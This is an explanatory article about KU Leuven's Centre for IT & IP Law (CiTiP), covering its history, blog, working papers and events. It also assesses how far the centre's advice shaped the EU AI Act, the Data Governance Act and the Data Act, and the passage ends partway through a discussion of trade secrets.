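# KU Leuven CiTiP: its blog, working papers and influence on EU technology policy

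## What is CiTiP, and how does it bring its research to the public?

The Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP) is a research centre at the Faculty of Law and Criminology of KU Leuven, a Belgian university near Brussels. Its researchers study the law of information technology and intellectual property, much of which now comes from the European Union. CiTiP is also a research group of imec, a Flemish institute for nanoelectronics and digital technology. According to imec's *CiTiP*, the centre has over 85 researchers. Two European projects it has worked with give lower figures, over 80 in AI4Europe's *KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP law* and over 70 in MediaFutures' *KU Leuven*. None of these figures is dated, so the differences may just reflect growth.

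AI4Europe lists the centre's fields as artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, data protection, e-health and pharmaceuticals, ethics, intellectual property, media and telecommunications, and cybersecurity. The centre teaches in Dutch and English on the Leuven and Brussels campuses. Much of its research takes place in large international projects where lawyers work with engineers and social scientists. The European Commission funds some of these projects.

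CiTiP traces its beginnings to 1989, according to LEFIS's conference announcement, *CiTiP 30th anniversary*. It grew out of ICRI, the Interdisciplinary Centre for Law and ICT. In a description of itself that a Belgian blog reposted as *The Interdisciplinary Centre for Law & ICT à Louvain* (2013), ICRI promised to contribute to "a better and more efficient regulatory and policy framework" for information technology. The centre therefore wanted to affect policy before it took its present name. The Flemish research register lists CiTiP as a research unit from 1 July 2014 (researchportal.be, *KU Leuven Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP)*).

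CiTiP seems to have a second predecessor, an intellectual property centre, which would explain the "IP" in its current name. The French national library's catalogue entry, *Centre de recherche en propriété intellectuelle. Belgique*, describes a centre with the Dutch abbreviation CIR, which the law faculties of KU Leuven and a Brussels university set up in 1988. The University of Edinburgh's *Three Decades @ the Crossroads of IP, ICT and Law conference*, a post by a librarian who attended the 2019 anniversary, links to a programme whose web address combines ICRI, CIR and CiTiP.

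CiTiP's tie to imec also goes back to ICRI, a founding member of IBBT, a Flemish digital research institute later renamed iMinds. iMinds then merged with imec, according to Alessandro Bruni, a researcher at the centre.

### How an EU law is made

Much of what CiTiP publishes responds to a particular stage of lawmaking. The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually starts by asking for views, sometimes on the basis of a White Paper that sets out options. RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals, traces the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to a 2020 Commission White Paper and a public consultation in which respondents preferred a risk-based approach. The Commission then proposes a text. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the Digital Fairness Act, on manipulative and addictive design in online services,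 reached this stage on 11 November 2026. Next, the European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments sit, each settle a position, then negotiate a common text and vote on it. After adoption, the Commission and expert bodies issue guidance, and industry and standards organisations help write the technical detail. An academic can answer the consultation, suggest amendments while Parliament and Council are still settling their positions, or comment on the guidance. The negotiations in between happen mostly behind closed doors, so a paper published then needs a negotiator to take it up.

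The EU can also amend a law it has already passed. The Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament approved in mid-June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the changes include later deadlines, lighter duties for smaller organisations, and new restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) gives the new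 dates for those duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as policing, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

### The working papers

The working paper series is the oldest of the centre's public channels with a clear starting date. The centre, then called ICRI, began the series on 1 June 2011 and put the papers on its own website and on SSRN, an online repository where legal scholars and social scientists post work before journal review. The stated purpose was to share findings with academics and practitioners and to get feedback. ICRI described the papers as documents "in progress" whose final versions might later be submitted elsewhere. The centre continued the series after changing its name to CiTiP. KU Leuven researchers also deposit and register publications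 of all kinds in Lirias, the university's own repository.

Five papers came out in 2011 and at least six in 2012, on subjects including electronic health records, bullying on social networks, copyright enforcement and the networks inside cars. A few dealt with laws that had been proposed but not yet passed. The ninth paper, by Jos Dumortier and Niels Vandezande, made "critical observations" on an EU regulation on electronic identification that the Commission proposed that same year, 2012. The eleventh, by Hans Graux, Jef Ausloos and Peggy Valcke, discussed the right to be forgotten. It also came out in 2012, when the Commission had just included such a right in its draft of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

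The main advantage of a working paper for anyone who wants to affect legislation is speed. Journal review can take a year or longer, and by then Parliament and Council may have fixed their positions. The drawback is that no outside referee has checked the argument. SSRN screens what it hosts but doesn't review it as a journal would, so a posting there isn't evidence that other specialists agree. A reader who wants to rely on a working paper should look for a later journal version and check whether the argument changed. The lack of review is perhaps less of a problem for legal analysis than for an experiment, since a reader can check the reasoning against the text of the law, but it matters more where a paper makes claims about markets or technology.

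### Courses and conferences

CiTiP's events reach people who don't usually read papers on SSRN. On 10 February 2025, eight days after the AI Act's first bans took effect, KU Leuven ran a one-day course in Bruges called *Navigating the EU AI Act*, for a fee of under 400 euros. Most of the seven lecturers were introduced as CiTiP researchers. The course covered the Act's structure, technical standards, liability, cybersecurity in medical devices, fundamental rights and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The organisers aimed it at developers, compliance lawyers, policymakers and public bodies.

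Two of the lecturers, Thomas Gils and Wannes Ooms, also worked at the Knowledge Centre Data & Society, a Flemish centre on the legal, ethical and social aspects of AI that CiTiP runs with research groups in Brussels and Ghent. The centre's output is more practical than the working papers, and explains the law to the people who must follow it with little attempt to change it. Its *Tijdlijn AI Act*, published after the 2026 amendment, is a one-page calendar of the changed deadlines. Its *AI Act transparantievereisten* is a three-step guide for organisations that use chatbots or publish AI-made text and images.

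KU Leuven has held a summer school on the law, ethics and policy of AI since 2021. Within MediaFutures, CiTiP ran webinars and workshops on legal topics and supplied accompanying toolkits.

The largest event on record is the anniversary conference of 4 October 2019, "Three Decades @ The Crossroads of IP, ICT and Law". LEFIS announced three keynote speakers (Karen Yeung, Reto Hilty and Luciano Floridi), eight parallel sessions and more than 30 speakers. The Edinburgh librarian says such conferences in and near Belgium draw judges, law firms, Microsoft, Google and Facebook, organisations of authors and publishers, national governments and "various EU bodies". Most attendees came from within two or three hours of Brussels by train.

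By the same account, the discussions were lively. In a session on content moderation, a lawyer for Facebook debated a representative of an NGO that works on platform liability and surveillance. The panel and the audience then pressed Google's European IP manager on Article 17 of the EU's Copyright Directive, which makes platforms such as YouTube responsible for what their users upload. In the keynote, Yeung criticised several common beliefs about technology, including that regulation stifles innovation and that "tech ethics" will fix whatever goes wrong. Yeung argued that regulation can also speed up innovation, and that ethics without law gives people no legitimate or effective protection. The conference brought researchers, companies and officials together for a day, but the librarian doesn't report what any of the officials did with what they heard.

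### The blog

CiTiP publishes most often on its blog, which is on the law faculty's website. It announced 16 posts on the social network Bluesky between 13 May and 4 November 2025, or two to three a month, with a gap over the summer. All are signed, and many of the authors are researchers at the centre. Seven of the 16 posts are about AI, nearly all of them about the AI Act. Most of the others deal with data law, including who is responsible for personal data in a shared "data space", whether the Data Governance Act applies to NFT platforms, and how access to public-sector information differs from its re-use. The rest cover topics such as ethical hacking under Belgian law, the regulation of brain technology and the protection of parts of products in EU design law. Longer arguments run over several posts, and one earlier series, on the Data Act, became a white paper.

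Most of the posts on AI are critical. One exception is by Eyup Kun, who pointed out a benefit that few people had discussed. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and Kun argued that security teams could use those logs to spot anomalies and attacks on AI systems.

Arno Cuypers wrote about crime prediction in a post that CiTiP announced on 10 June 2025. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts. According to the centre's summary, Cuypers argues that loopholes remain, and that people may still be labelled future criminals because of black-box tools, biased data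 and vague rules. Cuypers wants stronger safeguards.

The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". If a police force scores people only on age, address and social contacts, that is profiling, and the ban applies. If the score also uses facts that tie a person to a particular offence, the force can say that it no longer relies solely on profiling. A system that predicts where burglaries will happen, without scoring individuals, generally falls outside the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which reads the provision together with the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), likewise concludes that the Act does not prohibit crime prediction as such. The campaign group Fair Trials, which had sought a full ban since 2021, called the outcome partial when the negotiators reached their deal,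 in *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act*.

The post opens with a "homicide prediction" project that Britain's Ministry of Justice was reportedly developing. The example is vivid but weak, since Britain is outside the EU and the AI Act doesn't bind its government. Three weeks later, Statewatch's *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital prediction* (2025) provided better evidence, describing predictive systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. Their existence doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because some of them predict places and so escape the ban, but that is close to Cuypers's point. Systems that assess individuals and escape the ban count as high-risk, and after the 2026 amendment the high-risk duties start only in December 2027. Until then the Act places few demands on them, and the main protection comes from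 older law, in particular the EU's rules on police use of personal data. According to *Predictive policing and predictive justice*, a journal article of July 2026, the Act also creates a new legal basis for processing sensitive personal data without appropriate safeguards, and it fits poorly with those police rules.

Tatiana Duarte's post, which CiTiP announced on the same day, is about AI systems that infer emotions from a face, a voice or other biometric data. Here too the Act bans only some uses. Article 5(1)(f) forbids emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the ban covers only those two settings. Other emotion recognition systems are high-risk under Annex III, so police may use them under conditions. Duarte asks whether the science is good enough to build a robust system,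 and whether police use is compatible with a fair trial.

The Act itself partly supports Duarte. *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, raises doubts about whether such systems are reliable, since emotions and their expression differ between cultures, between situations and even within one person. If those doubts are justified, they also apply to police use. The usual defence of the narrower ban is that it addresses an imbalance of power as well as bad science, because employees and pupils can't easily refuse. But that defence is weak, since a suspect under questioning is hardly in a stronger position than an employee. The amendment delays the high-risk duties for these systems as well.

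Cuypers and Duarte want the Act to protect people more, while other academics think it already burdens companies too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo also calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real, writing that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The two camps could probably agree on that last point, because the delay doesn't change the wording of the bans on crime prediction and emotion recognition.

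Elisabetta Biasin and Marie Kohoutova wrote about a later stage, the guidance on how the AI Act applies to medical devices. Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must certify the device. A company that sells software for reading scans may therefore have to satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities work with the Commission, published questions and answers on how the two fit together. Al-Faruque (2025), in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products*, reports that they cover risk, conformity assessment and changes that a maker plans in advance, and that they clarify terms the laws use differently. In a post that CiTiP announced on 28 October 2025, Biasin and Kohoutova found that key gaps remained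 and made recommendations for the next version. Of all the posts, this one perhaps had the easiest route to an effect, because the group can revise its questions and answers without a vote in Parliament. The new deadline of August 2028 for AI in regulated products also gives the group more time to do so.

In a two-part post from June and July 2025, Vladimir Apraxine asks who gets to write the detailed rules for generative AI. The AI Act leaves much of this to two kinds of document. A code of practice under Article 56 sets out how the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, can meet their duties. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft, play a similar role for high-risk systems. Under Article 40, a company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. Apraxine argues that the Act fails to prevent an imbalance of power between companies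 and civil society organisations in drafting these documents, and he urges those organisations to engage actively with the bodies implementing the Act.

The wording of Article 56(3) supports Apraxine's argument. It lets the Commission's AI Office invite model providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process". For standards, Article 40(3) does call for a balanced representation of interests, but drafting takes years of committee meetings, and a large company can pay someone to attend them all. A code is voluntary, and the Commission has the last word on whether it is adequate, but a comment on Verfassungsblog in July 2025, just after the Commission published the code for general-purpose models, observed that it could become a regulatory benchmark even if not every company signed. Five months later, the Weizenbaum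 Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) similarly warned that heavy reliance on standards could shift regulatory power to private actors. Apraxine's first part appeared about two weeks before the code, which was late to change its text, but the harmonised standards were still being developed.

Victoria Hendrickx examined the phrase "trustworthy AI", which became prominent through ethics guidelines that an expert group presented to the Commission on 8 April 2019. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation's summary of the guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements, which range from human oversight and technical safety to privacy, fairness and environmental well-being. Hendrickx argues that the concept now covers so much that it risks becoming unattainable, and she calls for more clarity and more interdisciplinary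 research. Under Article 1 of the AI Act, the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI is one of the law's purposes, but Article 3, which sets out the definitions, doesn't define the term, and Recital 27 calls the seven principles non-binding. A company can breach the Act's specific duties, but not "trustworthiness" itself. The vagueness therefore does less harm in enforcement than in politics, where people who disagree about what the law should require can all say they favour trustworthy AI.

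## What has CiTiP told the European Commission about AI and data rules?

CiTiP researchers have contributed to replies to the Commission's public consultations, papers on proposed laws and joint letters from scholars, or to similar work. The main examples from 2020 to 2023 give the views of a partnership, individual authors or a society of scholars, and none is an official position of CiTiP. A consultation reply goes on file under the sender's name. A paper on a proposed law has no single addressee, so members of the European Parliament and national officials may use it as well as the Commission. A letter goes to a named commissioner or official and relies mainly on the reputation of those who sign it.

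### Feedback on the 2020 AI White Paper

The Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020 and took comments until 14 June. Ten days before the deadline, the Knowledge Centre Data & Society discussed it with a panel of experts from Flanders. Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *European Commission AI white paper* (2020) lists the eight main remarks. Three research groups produced them jointly: CiTiP, imec-SMIT at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and imec-MICT at Ghent University. As the law group, CiTiP may have contributed most to the legal remarks, but the Knowledge Centre doesn't credit any remark to a group or a person.

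Of these examples, this is the closest to a formal consultation reply. The Knowledge Centre called the session a consultation and turned the results into a report, but didn't say in its article whether it filed the report with the Commission, how many experts took part or how they settled disagreements. The Commission later counted about 1,200 replies to its own consultation, roughly 150 of them from universities and research institutes. With so many replies, a match between one remark and the final AI Act is weak evidence that the remark had any effect.

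The panel first complained that the White Paper named social welfare and human dignity as objectives without making clear what they meant, and it asked for well-defined terms. The AI Act defines neither, although Article 3 contains 68 definitions. Dignity has a legal source elsewhere, since Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares it inviolable and the AI Act aims to protect Charter rights. Social welfare has no comparable source, only a sentence on "social and environmental well-being" in Recital 27.

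The Act instead turns some of these aims into specific rules. For example, Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, in which an AI system rates people on their behaviour or character and the rating leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. Recital 31 gives dignity as one of the reasons for the ban. Companies can work with a rule like that more easily than with a definition of dignity, but such rules only help with problems the legislators foresaw.

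The panel was less united on how to define AI. It read the White Paper's definition as broader than the one from the Commission's expert group, which it thought focused on machine learning. On the whole, the panel considered the broader definition appropriate, but some participants found it too broad. The panel suggested that a definition would last longer if it referred more to scale, actions and consequences and less to infrastructure.

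The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did little of this. It defined AI partly through a list of techniques, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistics. Parliament and Council dropped the list. Article 3(1) of the final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The definition therefore covers a program that learns from past tax returns which new ones to audit, but not one that only applies thresholds set by officials.

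The final wording mentions a system's effects on its surroundings, as the panel wanted, but the test still depends on how the system works. The wording also closely follows the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the OECD is a much likelier source than the Flemish panel. Other parts of the Act are closer to the panel's interest in scale and consequences. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its use, and Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

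How broadly to define AI remained an open question after the negotiations. Article 96 of the AI Act required the European Commission to write guidelines on the definition, and it ran a targeted consultation to collect examples of AI systems. It published the guidelines in February 2025, almost five years after the panel met.

The panel's most pointed legal remark was that the White Paper's approach would create an "untenable hierarchy of rights", giving privacy and data protection more EU-wide protection against the risks of AI than other rights, such as equality. The panel wanted requirements for every use of AI with a relevant impact on equality or fundamental rights.

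The Act partly does this. Its high-risk list covers recruitment, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits, where discrimination is often the main worry. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. But most of the duties apply only to listed uses, so they don't cover a system that affects equality in some other way, however serious the effect. The advantage of a list is that a company can usually tell in advance whether the rules apply to it. The panel's test would protect more people, but every developer would have to judge for itself what a "relevant impact" is.

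Some of the remaining remarks fared better than others:

- The panel wanted training for employees and officials as well as students, and wanted the public to know its rights. The 2024 text of the Act required companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough (Article 4), and national authorities to have expert staff (Article 70). Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems.
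- It asked why the White Paper left out military AI, and suggested that the Commission address autonomous weapons and systems with both civilian and military uses. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Recital 24 explains why, and adds that a system sold for both purposes must comply.
- It proposed using the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as a "compass" for innovation. The Act mostly leaves environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct.

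The panel also asked for an addition on COVID-19 and contact-tracing apps. It expected a revised White Paper, but the Commission went straight to a legislative proposal. The panel also noted that the White Paper set out clearer steps for promoting AI than for making it trustworthy, and asked for a roadmap that covered both. The AI Act did set dates for making AI trustworthy, but the EU has since postponed some of them.

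### The white paper on the Data Governance Act

The Commission's proposal for the Data Governance Act, published in November 2020, provided a specific text to amend. It had three main parts. It set conditions for re-using public-sector data that others have rights in, such as health records or trade secrets. It regulated data intermediaries, which connect those who have data with those who want it, and barred them from using the data for their own purposes. It also created a register for organisations that collect data people donate for purposes such as medical research, which the Act calls "data altruism".

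*White Paper on the Data Governance Act* (2021) analysed the main provisions of the proposed Act and recommended amendments. Its eight authors were Julie Baloup (who later moved to the Commission), Emre Bayamlıoğlu, Aliki Benmayor, Charlotte Ducuing, Lidia Dutkiewicz, Teodora Lalova, Yuliya Miadzvetskaya and Bert Peeters. It offered "an academic perspective" to anyone involved in the debate on the proposal. The paper appeared in CiTiP's series, but the findings are those of its authors.

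Their main concern was that the proposal regulated data as an object, and even as an object of rights. They argued that this could make contradictions with the GDPR more likely "on the level of principles". The GDPR gives people rights against whoever processes information about them, such as the right to see it or have it corrected. It doesn't make anyone the owner of the information, and a company may share customer records only if it has a legal ground, such as consent. An object of rights is more like a patent or a piece of land, which the holder can license or transfer. If the law describes personal data in those terms, a company may think that holding the records entitles it to share them.

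The proposal's definition of "data holder" illustrates the difficulty. It covered both organisations and data subjects (the people the data is about) who had the right to grant access to data under their control. A hospital and a patient could therefore both be holders of the same medical record, although the GDPR puts them in very different positions. In the Commission's defence, the definition referred to rights that existed under other laws, so it arguably created no new ones. That is a good answer to the charge that the proposal broke a particular article of the GDPR, but it doesn't really answer the authors' objection, because a law can leave every article intact and still encourage people to treat personal data as goods.

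The Act adopted in 2022 is more carefully worded. Under Article 2(8), a person is no longer the "holder" of data about themselves. Article 1(3) adds that the Act creates no new legal basis for processing personal data, and that data protection law prevails in a conflict. Both changes fit the white paper's concern, but the EU's data protection authorities had raised similar objections in a joint opinion of March 2021. The authorities are the more likely cause of the changes, because the Commission had to consult one of them, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data. It had no such duty to consider a working paper. The Act also kept the term "data holder", and with it some of the language that raised concern in the white paper.

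Baloup and colleagues also asked how the proposal fitted with the European data spaces, which are shared arrangements for exchanging data within a field such as health or farming. The Commission was pursuing "horizontal" data laws for the whole economy alongside laws for particular sectors. According to the OECD's *European Data Governance Act*, the adopted Act supports data spaces in areas including health, energy, mobility, finance and public administration. The EU adopted a separate regulation for the health data space in 2025, so a hospital that shares records may now have to work out how that regulation, the Data Governance Act and the GDPR apply together.

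The authors also saw the proposal as a cornerstone of the EU's new policy of "digital sovereignty", roughly the aim of keeping control over Europe's data and technology. The adopted Act gives some support to this reading. Article 31 requires intermediaries and others to take reasonable steps to stop foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that would conflict with EU or national law. Non-EU intermediaries that offer services in the EU must also appoint a representative there. Such rules can protect trade secrets from a foreign court order, but they also add costs for companies that work across borders.

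Charlotte Ducuing later edited the *White Paper on the Data Act Proposal* (2022), a similar paper on the next data law, with Thomas Margoni and Luca Schirru. She also worked on liability for harm caused by AI systems, a subject that the AI White Paper had raised but the AI Act largely did not cover.

### Who pays for damage caused by AI

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability. The AI Liability Directive dealt with claims based on fault. Someone harmed by an AI system often can't see how it reached its output, so they can't easily prove that a mistake by the company led to the damage. The proposal would let a court order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the company's fault caused the output or the failure to produce one. The company could then try to rebut that presumption. The other proposal revised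 the older Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing evaluated both legislative proposals in *The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI* (2023). Extra-contractual liability is liability between parties who have no contract with each other, such as a pedestrian and the maker of a self-driving car. The paper presents its three authors' views. Unlike the Data Governance Act white paper, it appeared in a journal. Ducuing acknowledges research funding from KU Leuven.

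The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The AI Liability Directive progressed more slowly. According to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, the European Parliament's consumer protection committee held a "rather lively" first debate on it on 28 January 2025, more than two years after the Commission proposed it.

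The difference between the two matters to people whose loss isn't physical. The product liability rules cover injury, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination as such. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software can therefore use them, but a job applicant rejected by a biased system generally can't and has to rely mostly on national law. Jan De Bruyne taught the liability session at the Bruges course two weeks after the debate in Parliament, and KU Leuven had announced that he would illustrate "the remaining importance of national law".

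### The copyright letter from Leuven

On 24 April 2023 the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, sent its letter *Future agenda in the field of copyright law* (2023) to Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the internal market. The letter bears the place name Leuven, and Marie-Christine Janssens, then the head of CiTiP, signed it. She signed as chair of the Society and on behalf of its members, so the letter doesn't commit CiTiP to anything. Of the 22 scholars it lists, she is the only one from KU Leuven. The others work at universities and institutes from Cambridge to Cyprus, and the Society says that it has no funding and takes no instructions from interested parties.

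The Society wanted the EU to tidy up more than 15 directives and regulations on copyright and to fill gaps, such as who first owns a work. Its most ambitious request was a single EU copyright title to replace the separate national rights, which it had already proposed to an earlier commissioner in 2014. A film company could then hold one right for the whole EU, as it can with a trade mark. The Society also asked the Commission to reconsider the exceptions that let researchers copy works for text and data mining (computer analysis of large collections) and to find further ways to get authors fair payment.

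The scholars were more cautious about AI and data. They mentioned generative AI, the AI Act, the Data Act and the Data Governance Act, and advised against dealing with any of these "hastily" through copyright law, preferring to watch how the new laws and copyright affected each other. The argument for waiting was that nobody yet knew how courts would apply existing exceptions to AI training. The drawback was that developers were already training models on protected works, and a rule that came years later would do little for the creators of those works.

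Legislators soon acted. In June 2023 Parliament asked for the AI Act, rather than a copyright directive, to include a duty to disclose the use of copyrighted training data. Article 53 of the final Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The EU followed the Society's advice literally by leaving its copyright directives alone, but the scholars had wanted legislators to monitor developments patiently.

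### Guidelines, the Digital Omnibus and contract trials

Since the AI Act became law, the Commission has mostly asked for comments on how to apply it. In June 2025, for instance, it invited practical examples for its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. This kind of consultation suits a centre that advises companies and public bodies, because the Commission wants real cases more than general opinions.

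The Digital Omnibus combines an amendment to the AI Act with a linked proposal to change several data laws, including the GDPR, according to ENNHRI and Equinet, the European networks of human rights institutions and equality bodies. The data proposal would also merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act, which reopens the question of how to describe rights over data. The two networks complained that the proposals were going ahead without adequate impact assessments or public consultation. If they are right, outside experts had less opportunity than in 2020 to comment before the Commission settled on a text.

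The Knowledge Centre has also tried to gather more practical evidence through what it calls policy prototyping. In October 2025 it reopened a call for participants in a project on Article 25(4) of the AI Act, seeking AI providers, their suppliers and lawyers who had drafted IT contracts. Under this article, the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply with the Act. For instance, a company that builds recruitment software on another firm's model can't document its system properly if the other firm won't explain how the model works. The project studies the minimum that these agreements should contain.

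The results could help the Commission's AI Office, which the same article allows to draw up voluntary model terms for these contracts. But companies that volunteer for such a project are probably better prepared than most, and a clause that works for them may be too demanding for a small supplier without a legal department.

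## Did the final Data Act follow CiTiP's recommendations?

The Data Act is a good test of whether CiTiP's advice had any effect, because the centre's researchers published a list of requests during the negotiations, and this list can be compared with the final text. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. A farmer, for instance, can ask for the data from a tractor or have the manufacturer send it to an independent repair shop. The Act also lets public bodies demand company data in an emergency and makes it easier to switch cloud provider.

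The Commission proposed the Act on 23 February 2022. CiTiP ran a blog series on the proposal that summer, and Ducuing, Margoni and Schirru edited expanded versions of the posts into the white paper of 26 October 2022. The white paper is over 100 pages long and lists 18 contributors. Most of them worked alone or in small groups on one chapter of the proposal or one problem within it.

The contributors broadly supported the proposal. They were glad that the Commission had not created the property right in data that some had demanded, and they preferred rules on who may access data and on what terms. They were more cautious about data portability, the right to move data from one company to another. They had learned from the GDPR that this right achieves little unless the systems at both ends can exchange and use the data. They listed 17 recommendations in a table, eight of them labelled "clarification".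 Most of the others would add or remove a duty or make the Act fit better with other laws.

### What would count as influence?

Evidence of influence can be weak or strong, and four steps are worth keeping apart:

- Lawmakers could have read the work before they settled the text.
- An official document cites it, so somebody in or near the institutions probably did read it.
- The law changes in the direction that the researchers asked for.
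- Someone who took part in the negotiations credits the work with the change.

A paper can reach the third step without the second, because a law may change the way researchers wanted even if nobody in the negotiations had heard of them.

The white paper easily passes the first step. According to European Sources Online, Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 March 2023, the Council followed on 24 March, and the two reached a deal on 27 June. The white paper came out more than four months before Parliament adopted its position, and people outside the university noticed it. The think tank Open Future announced it the same day in *CiTiP publishes white paper on the Data Act proposal* (2022).

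However, the contributors were slightly out of date when they finished on 25 October. They wrote that no new official text had appeared, and commented only on the Commission's version. But Pilar del Castillo Vera, the rapporteur who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, had already produced a draft report with 94 amendments, dated 14 September (European Parliament, 2022). The contributors also mistakenly described a Council working party as part of the Parliament. These are small errors, but they suggest that the group was not following the negotiations closely.

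Six of the 17 requests show how the advice fared:

| Request | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Clarify "control of the technical design" in the definition of data holder | Partly adopted |
| Exclude public authorities from the data holders that must answer emergency requests | Adopted |
| Redraft Article 8(6) on trade secrets | Adopted |
| Protect users against trade-secret claims that block sharing | Partly adopted |
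| Remove the authorities' duty to "seek consistency" | Not adopted |
| Remove the opening words of the article on databases | Adopted |

### Who is a data holder?

Most duties in the Data Act fall on the "data holder". The Commission defined this as anyone with a legal right or duty to make data available or, for non-personal data, anyone able to do so "through control of the technical design of the product and related services". Elisabetta Biasin, who wrote the medical devices chapter for Ducuing and colleagues, asked how this applied to hospitals. A hospital may keep the data from its scanners, but it doesn't design them, so it seemed to fall outside the definition unless it altered a device so much that it became a manufacturer. The word "and" also left unclear whether a company had to control both the product and the services or just one.

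Parliament and Council removed the phrase. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, Article 2(13) defines a data holder as someone with a right or obligation under EU law, or national law based on it, "to use and make available data". The definition no longer depends on who controlled the design. But it is partly circular, because the Act imposes duties on data holders and then defines a data holder as someone with such duties. The hospital still has to work out its position from its contracts and other laws, so the request succeeded only in part.

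The EU's data protection authorities had asked for a clearer definition before Biasin did, in a May 2022 joint opinion that Biasin cites. Del Castillo Vera's draft didn't change the definition, so the new wording didn't come from it.

The request about public authorities concerned Chapter V, on exceptional needs. Article 14 of the proposal required a data holder to give data to a public body that demonstrated such a need. Because the definition of data holder covered any legal person, a ministry could apparently have used the article against a city council as well as a phone company. The contributors suggested excluding public authorities from the definition, to keep demands on business separate from exchanges between government bodies. The final Article 14 applies to data holders that are legal persons "other than public sectors [sic] bodies". Lawmakers changed the article instead of the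 definition, but the effect is what CiTiP's researchers wanted.

The timing is more consistent with CiTiP's influence here than for the other trade-secret and data-holder changes. The European Parliament's September draft limited Article 14 to legal persons to protect individuals, but it did not exclude public bodies such as city councils, which are also legal persons. However, the Commission had described the chapter's aim as access to data "held by enterprises", so anyone who compared the article with that aim could have spotted the mistake without CiTiP.

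### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A machine's data may reveal how the machine works, so a manufacturer may want to withhold data from its customers that the Act requires it to share.

Under Articles 4(3) and 5(8) of the proposal, manufacturers had to disclose trade secrets to users and third parties if the recipients kept them confidential. Article 8(6) stated that a duty to share data "shall not oblige the disclosure of trade secrets" unless EU law provided otherwise, "including Article 6 of this Regulation". The reference to Article 6 was puzzling because the main rules on disclosure were in Articles 4 and 5.

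In their chapter for Ducuing and colleagues, Ella De Noyette and Margoni suggested that Article 8(6) dealt only with disclosure without a duty of confidentiality, and that the reference was to Article 6(2)(c). That provision let a third party, such as a repair shop, pass data on to another company if the service required it. On this reading, the farmer and the repair shop had to keep the manufacturer's secret, but the next company did not unless a contract obliged it to. De Noyette and Margoni found this result odd and asked for a careful redraft.

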